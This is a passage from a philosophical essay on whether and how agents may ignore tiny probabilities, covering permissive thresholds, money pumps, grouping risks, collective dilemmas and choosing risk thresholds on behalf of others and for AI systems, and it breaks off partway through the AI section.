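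Other writers have denied that people may choose even the rate at which they discount the future. The economist W. S. Jevons thought that a person "of perfect good sense and foresight" would allow for the uncertainty of future pleasures but would not care when they came. Arthur Pigou blamed impatience on a faulty ability to see ahead, and Frank Ramsey on a weak imagination. Anyone who agrees with them will think that comparing a personal threshold to a discount rate counts against the threshold.

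### Belief

Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can permit more than one opinion. Roger White objects that if the same evidence made it rational either to believe something or to disbelieve it, a person could apparently do just as well by taking a pill that produced one of those opinions at random as by thinking the evidence through. This seems absurd, because the opinion the pill produces has no connection with the truth.

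The objection is less troubling for thresholds than for beliefs. A belief can be true or false, and choosing at random is a bad way to find the truth. But if several thresholds are permissible, an agent choosing among them isn't trying to discover any further fact, and choosing at random seems no worse than tossing a coin between two equally good holidays. Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives a practical example of the same freedom. Two people might get equal value from climbing Annapurna in the Himalayas, and suffer equally from a failed attempt, yet only the less cautious of them wants to go. Learning that the other is rational gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

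Pettigrew thinks that this freedom extends to credences, or degrees of confidence. Following William James, he argues that people can rationally care more about believing truths or more about avoiding errors, and that these attitudes lead to different credences. Two of the objections he answers also apply to a range of thresholds.

Sophie Horowitz asks what is good about being rational. She argues that people who permit almost any consistent set of credences can answer this, and so can people who permit only one, but that people who permit some and forbid others can't. People in this intermediate position have to find something good that all the permitted credences share and the forbidden ones lack. Monton's phrase "subjective within reason" puts him in that position too.

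Pettigrew replies with an example. Suppose the permitted credences in a claim run from 0.4 to 0.6. He measures accuracy with the Brier score, under which someone with credence c scores −2(1 − c)² if the claim is true and −2c² if it is false, so that zero is perfect. Everyone in the permitted range is certain to score at least −0.72, and anyone outside it might score less. The permitted credences therefore have something good in common, a guarantee against very poor accuracy. (Pettigrew adds that they must obey the laws of probability, because otherwise some alternative would score better whatever happened.)

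A permissivist about thresholds could similarly say that every permissible threshold protects the agent both from ruinous long shots and from neglecting ordinary dangers. This explains why it is good to be inside the range, but not why the range has those exact limits. Someone could still ask why the guaranteed score should be −0.72 instead of −0.8, or how ordinary a danger has to be.

Ginger Schultheis's objection concerns agents who don't know exactly where the range of permissible thresholds ends. Suppose an agent is sure that a threshold of 1 in a billion is permissible, but not sure about 1 in 100,000. Schultheis's principle implies that it would be irrational for the agent to choose 1 in 100,000 when a threshold they are sure about is available. So 1 in 100,000 isn't permissible after all, and neither is any other threshold the agent is unsure about. Permissivists could keep the original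 range only by saying that agents know exactly where it ends, and nobody knows that.

Pettigrew answers that a doubtful option may offer something that the safe ones don't. In his example, somebody is sure that credences from 0.4 to 0.6 are rational but unsure about 0.7. If the claim is true, a credence of 0.7 scores −0.18, while the best possible score in the safe range is −0.32. But it scores −0.98 if the claim is false, which is worse than the lowest possible score in the safe range, −0.72. Pettigrew thinks that somebody might reasonably risk being irrational for the chance of greater accuracy.

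This reply is harder to use for thresholds. Accuracy gives everyone the same way of scoring credences, whichever credence they start with, but thresholds have no similar score. An agent with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 thinks the higher threshold saves them from wasting resources on long shots, while an agent with a threshold of 1 in a billion thinks some of those long shots are well worth taking. Experience won't settle the matter either, because neither agent is likely to see many one-in-a-million long shots succeed.

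Another of Pettigrew's replies is more promising. What it is rational for people to believe may depend on their actual attitudes to risk, whether or not they know them. Expected utility theory already works like this, since under it people should act on the credences they have, even if they are unsure what those are. A person's threshold might likewise follow from how they actually feel about remote chances, whatever their doubts about the permissible range. But this reply supports a threshold that a person already has and could discover. It doesn't help Monton if people have no settled attitude to such small chances and create a threshold by deciding on one.

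### Does an upper limit on utility do better?

Some people avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on utility, which leaves probabilities alone. Pruss, replying to a commenter who takes this view, says it raises the same question, because something has to determine where the limit lies. The axioms that entail a limit don't determine how high it is.

Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) that a very high limit on value can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. If no outcome can be worth more than M units, a chance p of anything is worth at most p × M. With a limit of 10^20 units, the mugger's 10^-16 chance can be worth up to 10,000 units, so Pascal should hand over his wallet for a big enough promise. To be sure of keeping a wallet worth one unit, he needs a limit no higher than 10^16. Choosing M is therefore much like choosing a probability threshold of 1/M for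 decisions in which one unit is at stake.

The commenter answers that nobody needs to choose M, because it follows from a person's preferences. If utilities are defined by preferences between gambles, then anyone who always refuses extreme long shots has a limit on their utilities, and enough questions about their preferences would reveal it. This is a reasonable reply, but Monton can say the same, since he also infers his threshold from what he would pay for a gamble.

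A limit on utility has an advantage over a threshold. A threshold is the same whatever the agent has to give up, but with a limit of M units, an agent who must give up s units always refuses chances smaller than s/M, so the cut-off rises with the size of the sacrifice. If the limit is 10^16 units and each happy day is worth one unit, Pascal never gives up a day for a chance below 10^-16, and never gives up 10,000 days, or about 27 years, for a chance below 10^-12. A limit also takes effect gradually, because extra value counts for less and less as the total approaches it.

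That gradual decline also has difficulties. Pruss argues that it is always worth enduring a minute of mild pain to double one's years of bliss, however many years one already has. If so, N minutes of pain are worth enduring for N doublings. He assumes that N minutes of pain are at least N times as bad as one minute, and concludes that the value of bliss must rise without limit. The commenter rejects the assumption that pain adds up this way.

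Where the limit on utility lies also determines when agents must make strange choices like the one in Beckstead and Thomas's utopia. Barrett considers such choices worse than fanatical, because they favour a tiny chance of a small gain over a near-certainty of a much larger one. Defenders of limited utility therefore also rely on an unexplained number, and its exact value can matter as much as that of ε.

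### Rounding down when the evidence is too coarse

Clatterbuck tries to find a threshold that nobody has to choose. She distinguishes the chance of an event, according to some model of the world, from a person's uncertainty about which model is true. At a well-regulated casino with a 38-slot roulette wheel, the chance of red is known to be 18 in 38. At a strange casino, a player might think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or to always land on black. The player's probability for red is about 24%, which partly reflects their uncertainty about the wheel.

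Tiny probabilities in real decisions are usually of the second sort. People give some very small probability to the mugger keeping the promise because they can't rule it out. They have no model of how often muggers keep such promises, and too little evidence to choose between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 billion.

Clatterbuck compares this to measuring a board with a ruler marked only in centimetres. The ruler shows that the board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, and probably near the middle of that range, but it can't distinguish 10.4 from 10.6. Evidence likewise has a limited resolution, which is how far apart two probabilities must be for the evidence to tell them apart. Her argument runs as follows:

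1. If the evidence can't distinguish between two probabilities, a rational agent may treat them as the same when deciding.
2. For very improbable events, the evidence usually can't distinguish the probability from zero.
3. So a rational agent may usually treat such probabilities as zero.

The threshold now depends on the quality of the evidence. The same reasoning allows an agent to treat 0.50001 as 0.5, so small probabilities don't get a special rule. It also better answers the complaint about abrupt change. Maximising expected utility may be the right principle at every probability, but below a certain level people know too little to follow it.

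Monton makes a similar point about muggers. Suppose Pascal keeps his wallet in case a second mugger comes along with an offer twice as good. This is wise if the probability of a second mugger is more than half the probability that the first will pay. Nobody can compare these probabilities reliably, and there are countless other remote possibilities to consider. Monton would prefer that his big decisions not depend on tiny adjustments to the probabilities.

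The argument doesn't apply when the chances are known. A fair coin has a 1 in 2^50 chance of landing tails 50 times in a row, and we don't need more evidence to be sure of that figure. So Clatterbuck's proposal deals with the mugger but not with the St. Petersburg game, and she leaves open whether agents may ignore small chances that are known.

Rounding a tiny probability down to zero can also seem reckless. Clatterbuck imagines that the evidence puts a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid between zero and 1 in 900 million. Treating the chance as zero means giving up what may be a real opportunity to save everyone. She thinks the agent may act on any probability in the range, and should take the consequences of a mistake into account. Wasting money on a missile is much less bad than letting the asteroid hit, so here the agent should act on one of the higher figures. Rounding down is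 more reasonable when launching the missile also carries a remote danger, for instance if terrorists might steal it and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

This flexibility restores some of the freedom that the proposal was meant to remove. It would be wishful or fearful thinking to believe that an asteroid strike was more likely because it would be worse. Clatterbuck can reply that the agent only accepts a figure in order to act, as an engineer might ignore friction in a calculation without believing there is none. But a rule about which figures to act on is a rule about decisions, and agents with the same evidence might follow different rules.

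She concedes that some arbitrariness returns. Her theory doesn't settle whether someone who is 75% confident that a probability is high enough to matter is still uncertain enough to be allowed to ignore it. She nevertheless thinks that "some progress has been made" because the evidence at least limits where the threshold can go. She also raises the worry that people may always give some credence to a model on which the event is impossible. Zero would then always be within the range, and rounding down would always be permissible.

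The proposal does restrict the donor who adopted a threshold of 1 in 10 trillion in order to keep $4,000. To ignore the donation's effect, that donor would have to show that the evidence about pandemics is too poor to distinguish the effect from zero, and better evidence could prove them wrong.

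## Thresholds that change over time or differ between people

If several thresholds are permissible, an agent could adopt one on Monday and another on Tuesday, and switching can leave the agent worse off. Suppose an agent owns a ticket with a 10^-9 chance of paying 10^12 units.

1. On Monday the agent's threshold is 10^-6. The ticket's chance of paying is below that, so the agent treats it as worthless and sells it to a trader for 1 unit.
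2. On Tuesday the agent switches to a threshold of 10^-12. The ticket now counts, and it is worth 10^-9 × 10^12 = 1,000 units.
3. The trader offers to sell the ticket back for 900 units, and the agent accepts.

The agent now has the same ticket and 899 fewer units. If the agent switches back on Wednesday, the trader can repeat the trades. Yet each trade was sensible given the threshold the agent held at the time, and both thresholds might be permissible.

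People can lose money like this without being irrational. Someone who sells a piano cheaply, takes up music a year later and pays more to get it back has only been unlucky. An agent who foresees the switch can also avoid the loss. On Monday they know that selling the ticket will lead them to spend 900 units on something they now consider worthless, so they keep it. This doesn't help people who switch on a whim, because they can't foresee the switch.

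### Switching without a reason

Permissivists, who think the same evidence can permit several opinions, face a similar problem. Pettigrew calls it "brute shuffling", a term from Michael Bratman. Suppose three sets of credences are all permissible, and someone moves quickly from one to the next without a good reason, such as new evidence, a fresh look at old evidence or a new concept. This looks irrational, but it is hard for a permissivist to explain why, since each set is permissible.

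Pettigrew's answer depends on whether the person still relies on their old credences. If they do, they expect those credences to be more accurate than any alternative, so changing them without new evidence is irrational by their own standards. But they might abandon their credences and choose again from scratch. Pettigrew thinks this is neither rational nor irrational, because the person is giving up the perspective from which they make decisions.

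The first part of this answer works fairly well for thresholds. An agent with a threshold of 10^-6 expects that switching to 10^-12 would make them spend 900 units on a worthless ticket. An agent with a threshold of 10^-12 expects that switching to 10^-6 would make them sell a ticket worth 1,000 units for 1. So neither has a reason to switch while relying on their current threshold.

The second part is more worrying. Pettigrew says that people rarely abandon their basic attitudes, partly because replacing credences about thousands or millions of possibilities would take enormous effort. A threshold is a single number, so replacing it would take much less effort. He also says that people sometimes abandon an attitude when they realise it is arbitrary, and anyone who has picked a threshold from a wide range is likely to realise quite soon that their choice was arbitrary.

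Committing to one threshold for life would prevent the loss of 899 units, but it would also stop people from correcting mistakes. Someone who adopts Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 at age 20, and later notices how many everyday dangers fall below it, ought to be able to lower it.

A better rule would let agents switch thresholds only for a reason. But permissivists think reasons don't settle which threshold in the permissible range an agent should have, so they need to say what could justify moving from one to another. Unlike a trader's offer, a lasting change in how someone feels about remote chances might be enough, just as a new interest in music is enough to justify buying back a piano.

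### Thresholds that vary with the decision

Some defenders of discounting might let the threshold vary from one decision to another. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that this doesn't rescue the view from a more general problem:

1. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and intuitively none of these should be ignored.
2. Discounters therefore need a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore.
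3. Any precise procedure either leads to verdicts as fanatical as those of expected utility theory or produces preferences that go round in a circle.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes a procedure that reintroduces fanaticism by averaging improbable outcomes together until their combined probability reaches the threshold, here one in a million. Suppose a prospect offers a 1 in 1.5 million chance of 10 million units, an equal chance of 1 unit, and otherwise nothing. Each prize alone is too unlikely to count. Together they have a probability of about 1.3 in a million and an average value of just over 5 million units, so the prospect is worth about 6.7 units. The agent would give up a sure unit for it, almost entirely because of the 10 million unit prize, which the threshold was supposed to exclude.

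The post proposes a fix, which is to average only prizes of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten of each other. This fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times as large as the one before. No two are similar enough to average, so the agent ignores them all. The post acknowledges this failure, but suggests that probably no theory can evaluate such a lottery sensibly.

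An agent can have circular preferences if it compares options in pairs and ignores any difference that is too unlikely. Three equally likely states are enough to show this in a toy case, with an unrealistically high threshold of 0.4.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B is one unit better than A in two of the states, which have a combined probability of 2/3. It is two units worse in the remaining state, but the agent ignores that difference because its probability is only 1/3. So the agent prefers B to A, and for the same reason prefers C to B and A to C. A trader could charge the agent a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. With a threshold of one in a million, the same thing happens on a wheel with two million slots.

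Comparing each option with doing nothing, instead of with the other options, avoids the circle but creates another problem. Kosonen imagines two space programmes that might extend humanity's remaining billion years, and an agent whose threshold is just above 2%. Programme 1 offers a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. Programme 2 offers a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. The agent ignores the chance of five billion years in both programmes, so Programme 2 looks better, with an expected 1.04 billion years against 1.03 billion. But in Kosonen's example, Programme 1 does at least as well as Programme 2 whatever happens, and sometimes better.

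Tail discounting can't produce circular preferences, because it scores each prospect independently of the alternatives. It therefore faces the other side of Cibinel's dilemma and can lead to fanatical choices. In Barrett's example, it leads a donor to favour a 10^-18 chance of success once there is a separate 1% chance of an equally large future.

According to Cibinel, letting the threshold vary with context leads either to more fanatical judgements or to more circles. With the wheel, for example, an agent can remove the circle by lowering the threshold until the rarest slot counts, but a larger wheel creates a new circle at the new threshold. Someone who keeps lowering the threshold in response will eventually count the long shots they wanted to ignore. Making the threshold vague doesn't obviously help, since every way of making it precise faces the same dilemma. Cibinel concludes that we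 must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or question whether a general theory of rational choice is possible.

Barrington has more specific objections to flexible thresholds, based on cases of people with absolute duties, which no benefit can outweigh. Boris, a military commander, must not kill civilians and ignores any state with a probability below 0.003. He may not test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building with 100 people inside. Doris has the same missile, but in her case there is a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 people inside and a 0.002 chance of hitting one with 101. She ignores both possibilities and fires.

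Halving Doris's threshold, because her risk is split in two, would give the right answer. But this kind of adjustment causes a problem for Morris, whose missile has a slightly less than 0.003 chance of going astray and who is therefore permitted to test it. Suppose he will also win one of 400 prizes if the test succeeds. Each prize has a probability of about 0.0025, so he has to lower his threshold to take account of them. The risk to civilians then counts too, so adding the prizes makes the test forbidden.

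Tail discounting handles all three commanders. It combines the two ways Doris's missile could kill people, and it can ignore Morris's small risk without ignoring his prizes. Barrington's objection is therefore strongest against rules applied to each state separately.

Another proposal is to set the threshold after looking at the options. For example, a doctor has a clear vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and a pink one with a 1 in a million chance. To avoid treating them as equally good, the doctor sets the threshold at 1 in 50 million, which makes the clear vaccine better than no vaccine and the pink one worse. If a blue vaccine with a 1 in a billion risk then becomes available, the doctor has to lower the threshold to favour it over the clear one. The clear vaccine now looks worse than no vaccine, though its risk has not changed. If a death is only finitely bad,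 the doctor can avoid this problem by keeping one threshold and using ordinary expected utility to break ties.

Barrington also considers giving each act its own threshold. In one example, you have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is at home, which happens on one random night a year. You ignore chances below 1 in 350, so you ignore the 1 in 365 chance that he is at home tonight, and you play. A rich friend then offers you a bet in which you win a billion dollars if your housemate is at home and pay one cent if he isn't. You ought to take this bet, so betting needs a lower threshold than playing.

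But suppose that picking up a gold trumpet means both playing and accepting the bet, while picking up a silver one means only playing. If you ignore the chance that your housemate is at home, the gold trumpet costs you a cent. If you count it, the possible broken promise outweighs the billion dollars. Either way you choose silver, although gold differs only by adding an excellent bet. This result depends on the duty being absolute. If breaking the promise were less bad than a billion dollars is good, a low threshold would lead you to choose gold.

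### A money pump for a fixed threshold

Kosonen's Independence Money Pump shows that a fixed threshold doesn't fully protect an agent from traders. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, again unrealistically high.

1. The agent holds a ticket that pays 1,000 units if a certain event happens. The event has a probability of 1.5%, so the ticket is worth 15 units, or about 5 with the tails removed.
2. The agent knows that if the event happens, a trader will offer to swap the 1,000 units for a coin toss that pays a million units on heads. A 50% chance is far above the threshold, so the agent would accept.
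3. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to having a 0.75% chance of a million units. This is below the threshold, so the agent considers it worthless.
4. The trader now offers a similar ticket with no later swap, for a fee of 1 unit. The agent pays.

The agent could have had the same thing for free by keeping the original ticket. The problem is that the agent prefers the coin toss to a sure 1,000 units, but prefers a 1.5% chance of 1,000 units to a 1.5% chance of the coin toss. This violates the independence axiom, which requires the preference between two prospects to stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion.

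A lower threshold doesn't remove the problem. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the first event could be a coin toss, and the later swap could offer a 1 in 1.5 quadrillion chance of a huge prize. The chance of winning the prize would then be below the threshold before the coin toss and above it afterwards.

Kosonen considers several ways for the agent to avoid paying:

- **Ignore later choices.** The agent keeps the ticket without thinking about the swap. But a trader can reverse the order of the offers. Starting with a 0.75% chance of a million, the agent pays 1 unit for a 1.5% chance of 1,000, and swaps back if the event happens. They end up with the original chance and less money.
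- **Make a plan and stick to it.** The agent decides in advance to refuse the coin toss, and does so. This is called resolute choice, and it works in this case.
- **Avoid plans they would reject.** The agent refuses any option that might lead them to follow a plan they wouldn't have chosen at the start. But both paying and not paying lead to such plans, so this rule gives no advice.
- **Never pay for something available for less.** This prevents the original loss, but Kosonen finds it arbitrary to forbid these plans while allowing others that the agent likes even less. A trader can also get round the rule by offering a ticket with a minutely different chance of paying.

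Resolute choice looks like the best of these, but Kosonen argues that it can commit a discounter to a terrible gamble. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of facing a gamble with a 49% risk of an arbitrarily bad catastrophe and a 51% chance of a trivial gain. If they don't face the gamble, they get the trivial gain anyway. Planning to take the gamble carries an overall catastrophe risk of 0.98%, which is below the threshold, so the agent plans to take it. If they then face the gamble, they could still decline it and get nothing, but a resolute agent follows the plan and accepts a 49% risk of catastrophe for almost no benefit.

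Even an agent who rejects resolute choice would want to lock in this gamble beforehand. So the case is a problem for discounters whether or not anyone exploits them. It also complicates the answer to brute shuffling. Before the event, the agent wants their later self to ignore a 49% risk, which is the same as wanting a much higher threshold later. An agent's present threshold can therefore give them a reason to change it.

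Kosonen thinks the Independence Money Pump greatly weakens the case for discounting, but considers a related money pump less serious. In the related one, an agent whose chance of a prize is just below the threshold will pay a substantial amount to raise it just above, however small the increase. Kosonen considers this less serious because the agent gets a better chance of the prize in return, and a smooth discount function reduces the amount they would pay. Kosonen also notes that people who maximise expected utility with no upper limit on utility face money pumps of their own, so giving up discounting doesn't guarantee protection from exploitation.

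### Which decisions to judge together

Monton and Nicholas J. J. Smith advise judging similar decisions together, but they leave the agent to decide what counts as similar. Suppose a driver has a threshold of one in a million, lives five miles from work, and faces a 1 in 500 million risk of death per mile. Whether the risk exceeds the threshold depends on how many trips the driver groups together.

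| Trips judged together | Distance | Risk of death | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip to work | 5 miles | 1 in 100 million | Ignores the risk |
| A week of commuting | 50 miles | 1 in 10 million | Ignores the risk |
| A year of commuting | 2,500 miles | 1 in 200,000 | Wears a seatbelt |

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that without grouping, the driver can be inconsistent. They might think a seatbelt is worth wearing on a 500-mile journey, but decide at the start of each mile that the next mile is too safe to bother wearing one.

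The post also applies grouping to the devil's swaps in Beckstead and Thomas's story. The agent treats each tiny drop in probability as zero but keeps a running total, and counts the drops once the total is large enough. The agent still has to stop swapping at the threshold.

How an agent groups risks matters as much as their threshold. If an agent with threshold ε judges k similar risks together, each one counts when its probability is larger than about ε/k. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 who groups 10,000 trips treats each trip much like someone with a threshold of 1 in 100 million who judges each trip alone. People with the same threshold can also behave differently if they group risks differently, so letting agents choose their thresholds does little to determine their behavior unless something also fixes how they group their decisions.

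There is no obvious way to fix this. Suppose the same driver plans to travel 300 miles by car and 20 miles by bicycle. The risks of death are about 0.6 and 0.57 in a million, so the driver ignores both risks if they judge them separately, but neither if they judge them together. Dying on a bicycle is no better than dying in a car, which is a good reason to combine the two risks. But that is also a reason to add the risks from stairs, medicines and everything else that might be fatal. If the driver may instead separate driving from cycling, it is hard to see why they can't also separate main roads from side roads, and so ignore almost any risk.

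People who ignore tiny probabilities come closer to maximising expected value when they consider more decisions together. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most cautious people would prefer to maximise expected value throughout when they think about the larger series to which a moral decision belongs. This is persuasive for risks like those of driving, which become substantial over a lifetime, but less so for extreme long shots, because even a billion independent chances of 10^-16 add up to only about 1 in 10 million.

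A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives a practical reason for grouping that requires no change to the theory. If a driver talks themselves out of wearing a seatbelt today, the same reasoning will probably persuade them tomorrow. Today's decision therefore affects many later trips and may by itself create a risk above the threshold. This reason is weaker for decisions that are unlikely to influence others.

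### A trader between two people

Suppose Ann's threshold is 10^-6 and Bill's is 10^-12. The trader buys the ticket with a 10^-9 chance of 10^12 units from Ann for 1 unit and sells it to Bill for 900. The trader makes 899 units, the same profit as with the agent who switched.

This time nobody ends up worse off by their own standards. Ann exchanged something she considers worthless for 1 unit, and Bill paid 900 units for something he values at 1,000. Antique dealers make money in the same way. Ann and Bill could have done better by trading directly, but failing to find each other isn't irrational.

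If permissivism is false and there is one correct threshold for everybody, Ann or Bill or both have misjudged the ticket, and the trader is exploiting a mistake. If permissivism is true and both thresholds are permissible, the trader profits only from a difference in taste. So the trade isn't evidence for either view. But if Ann sold because she didn't realise what the prize was, or thought that 10^-9 meant impossible, the trader is taking advantage of her ignorance.

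The trade is more worrying if Ann and Bill share a bank account. The couple then start with a ticket and end with the same ticket and 899 fewer units, even though neither has changed their mind. A group whose members have different thresholds can lose money just like a single person who switches thresholds.

### When everyone ignores a small risk

Groups can also do badly when all their members have the same threshold. Suppose a million people each have a threshold of 10^-6, and each runs an independent 10^-7 risk of causing a disaster. Each could remove their own risk at a small cost, but they all ignore it. The chance of at least one disaster is

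1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Derek Parfit called cases like this each-we dilemmas. Each person does what their theory recommends, but together they do worse by that theory's own standards. Kosonen points out that, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, this can happen even when everyone is altruistic and accepts the same morality. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, though enough of them together would probably succeed. Each operator ignores the tiny chance of making a difference and avoids the small burden of trying, so the asteroid hits.

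Under expected utility theory, a tiny chance of preventing an enormous disaster can be worth pursuing, just as voting can be worthwhile because a single decisive vote would affect millions of people. Discounters can't use this reasoning when the chance is below their threshold.

Kosonen thinks people in these dilemmas need to consider what everyone can achieve together. They could, for example, choose thresholds low enough to prevent the dilemmas. In the case of the million people, each would need a threshold no higher than 10^-7. The threshold would then depend on how many others face similar choices, so it would no longer be purely personal. If only half of the million people lowered their thresholds and removed their risks, the chance of disaster would still be about 4.9%, and the other half would benefit without taking any precautions.

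The alternative is to keep the threshold but add up the probabilities across people, as Monton and Smith do for one person's choices over time. A donor who uses Condorcet's threshold would ignore the effect of a single $10,000 donation to AI safety. But on Kosonen's estimates, a hundred thousand such donations lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100,000, which is just above the threshold. If the donor reasons as a member of this group, they should count their donation.

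Adding probabilities together works only if they are sufficiently independent. If a vast number of people meet Pascal's mugger, he has magical powers in every case or in none. The chance that any of them gets the reward is therefore still tiny, and they can all keep their wallets.

Several theories might explain why a person should think as part of a group. Perhaps groups have reasons to act, which give their members reasons to do their part. Perhaps people can help bring something about even when their own contribution almost certainly makes no difference. Another possible explanation is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what it indicates about the world. If the asteroid operators think alike, one operator's decision to try is evidence that the others will try too. But this explanation doesn't work when a person's decision is only weak evidence of what others will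 do.

It is also unclear whether the group includes children, animals, possible aliens or AI, as Kosonen points out. If anyone is left out, a new dilemma can arise between them and the rest, but including everyone might mean that people hardly ever ignore a small chance. What someone ought to do on Earth could then depend on how many strangers face similar choices in a distant galaxy.

Uncertainty about the size of the group creates a further puzzle. Suppose an agent thinks there is a tiny chance that countless others face similar choices. An agent who ignores that chance treats the group as small, which seems to justify ignoring it, while an agent who takes it into account treats the group as large, which seems to justify that choice too.

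## Choosing a threshold for others and for an AI system

Letting people set their own thresholds is easiest to defend when they bear the consequences. In 1877 the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who suspects his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Suppose the owner instead puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 20,000, adopts Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and skips the repairs. Even if that threshold is permissible, the emigrants have a complaint, because he applied it to their lives as well as his own money.

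Pettigrew argues, in discussing Clifford's case, that a rational choice can be morally wrong even if it is based on rational credences and decent values. He thinks that people who decide for others must also consider the others' attitudes to risk. In his example, two friends are roped together in mist on a Scottish mountain. The leader must either press on to the summit, risking serious injury, or turn back. They value the summit and their safety equally, but the leader is bold and the friend is cautious. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the leader to press on. But if the cautious friend were leading, it would not be wrong for him to turn back. Cautious people seem to count for more in such decisions, although Pettigrew doubts that one very cautious person should decide for a whole population.

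### Buchak's rule for deciding on another's behalf

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, offers a more definite rule. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat brings great relief for a spasm but intense pain for a pulled muscle. Ice does nothing for a spasm and helps a pulled muscle a little. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks that someone who doesn't know what the acquaintance would prefer should choose ice. The rule has two parts:

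1. If you know someone's attitude to risk, choose for them as they would choose for themselves.
2. If you don't, choose as if they had the most cautious attitude within reason.

The phrase "within reason" excludes people who never leave home for fear of an accident. It also allows applying heat if a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely.

Buchak justifies this by arguing that a decision-maker has something to explain whenever another choice would have turned out better, and more to explain when the person ends up badly off. For example, someone in intense pain can ask why the helper didn't use ice, and "it might have been a spasm" is a poor answer.

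The rule concerns attitudes to risk in general, but it can also be applied to thresholds. The first part then means using the other person's ε. The second part, which calls for caution, gives different answers for benefits and harms. Caution means not relying on a remote chance of a benefit, which favours the highest reasonable threshold, but guarding against a remote chance of harm, which favours the lowest. If reasonable thresholds run from 10^-12 to 10^-6, for example, the cautious choice is to ignore a 10^-9 chance of a benefit but take a 10^-9 chance of harm into account.

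| What the decision-maker knows | Chance of a great benefit | Chance of a great harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person's threshold is 10^-6 | Ignore | Ignore |
| The person's threshold is 10^-12 | Count | Count |
| Nothing about the person's threshold | Ignore | Count |

No single ε produces the bottom row. Buchak's theory of risk supports an even stronger conclusion about harms, because any risk function r that is cautious throughout gives a harm a weight at least equal to its probability. A harm with probability q gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − q). If r(p) = p², for example, a 10^-9 chance of harm gets a weight of about 2 × 10^-9, twice its probability, while a 10^-9 chance of benefit gets only 10^-18. Ignoring remote harms is therefore the opposite of caution, and someone deciding for a stranger could justify it only if every reasonable person ignored harms that small. Monton can say that they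 do because he thinks discounting is compulsory, but Nicholas Smith can't because he thinks it is optional.

This makes the decision-maker vulnerable to threats. Suppose a stranger promises the client a fortune in return for the client's wallet, and the promise has a 10^-9 chance of being kept. A trustee who follows the bottom row ignores the promise. If the stranger instead threatens the client with an equally unlikely disaster, the trustee must count the threat and hand over the wallet if the disaster is bad enough. A defender of Buchak's rule could reply that nobody reasonable would hand it over, but then the lowest reasonable threshold has to be above 10^-9, and above the probability of any other threat that nobody should give in to. The trustee would then have to ignore real dangers that are equally unlikely.

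Others doubt that harms deserve this priority. In an example from Buchak, a driver finds that the seatbelts in the back of a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to make them late by fixing the seatbelts. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) reply with the example of a financial planner who invests more cautiously than the client would like. The client loses a chance of higher returns and can reasonably complain. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that assuming such losses matter less than losses of money the client already has means assuming a strong aversion to risk from the start.

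A person denied a tiny chance of a benefit has only a weak complaint, because they would almost certainly have gained nothing. But a health adviser who denies each of ten million patients a one-in-a-million chance of a cure can expect to prevent ten cures. Buchak (2026) argued in a conference talk that taking risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among many.

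The cautious option can also be hard to identify. Some philosophers argue that if we should be cautious on behalf of future people, preventing human extinction becomes less attractive, because humanity's survival carries serious risks too. Andreas Mogensen disputes that respecting future people's attitudes to risk requires such caution.

### Whether a threshold deserves deference

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), sets out three views about choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is known: the decision-maker may use any rational attitude, must use one particular attitude whatever the other person thinks, or must defer to the other person. Buchak favours deference. Luc Bovens thinks people may be more cautious for others than the others would be for themselves, since they don't want a disaster to happen while they are responsible. In a meta-analysis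 that Thoma cites, people's choices for others had little to do with what they predicted the others would choose, and were sometimes more cautious than their own choices and sometimes less.

Thoma suggests asking why an attitude to risk matters to the person who has it. Suppose one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, while another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. A cautious patient would choose the first, but her doctor chooses the second, and she loses no time. She has still lost something she cares about if she minds having her life gambled with, but not if she is cautious only as a way of getting more years of life.

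A threshold seems to be more like the first kind of caution. Monton's discounters ignore small probabilities so that their lives will go well, not because they object to small probabilities as such, and a doctor who used a different reasonable threshold could be pursuing the same end. Respect for people's autonomy might still be a reason to defer to their thresholds, but Thoma doubts that it applies to every habit. Someone who always takes the left-hand of two identical lettuces has no claim that others should do the same when shopping for them. A threshold picked from a wide range for no particular reason looks similar to the lettuce habit. A settled attitude to remote chances, which the person regards as part of their character, has a better claim to deference.

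### Who decides for an AI system

A designer who leaves the threshold out has in effect set it at zero. According to Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the standard approach to designing an artificial agent is to specify a measure of how well it achieves its goals, then program or train it to maximise the expected value of that measure. If the measure has no upper limit, an agent that did this perfectly would be as fanatical as any other maximiser.

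At least four parties might decide.

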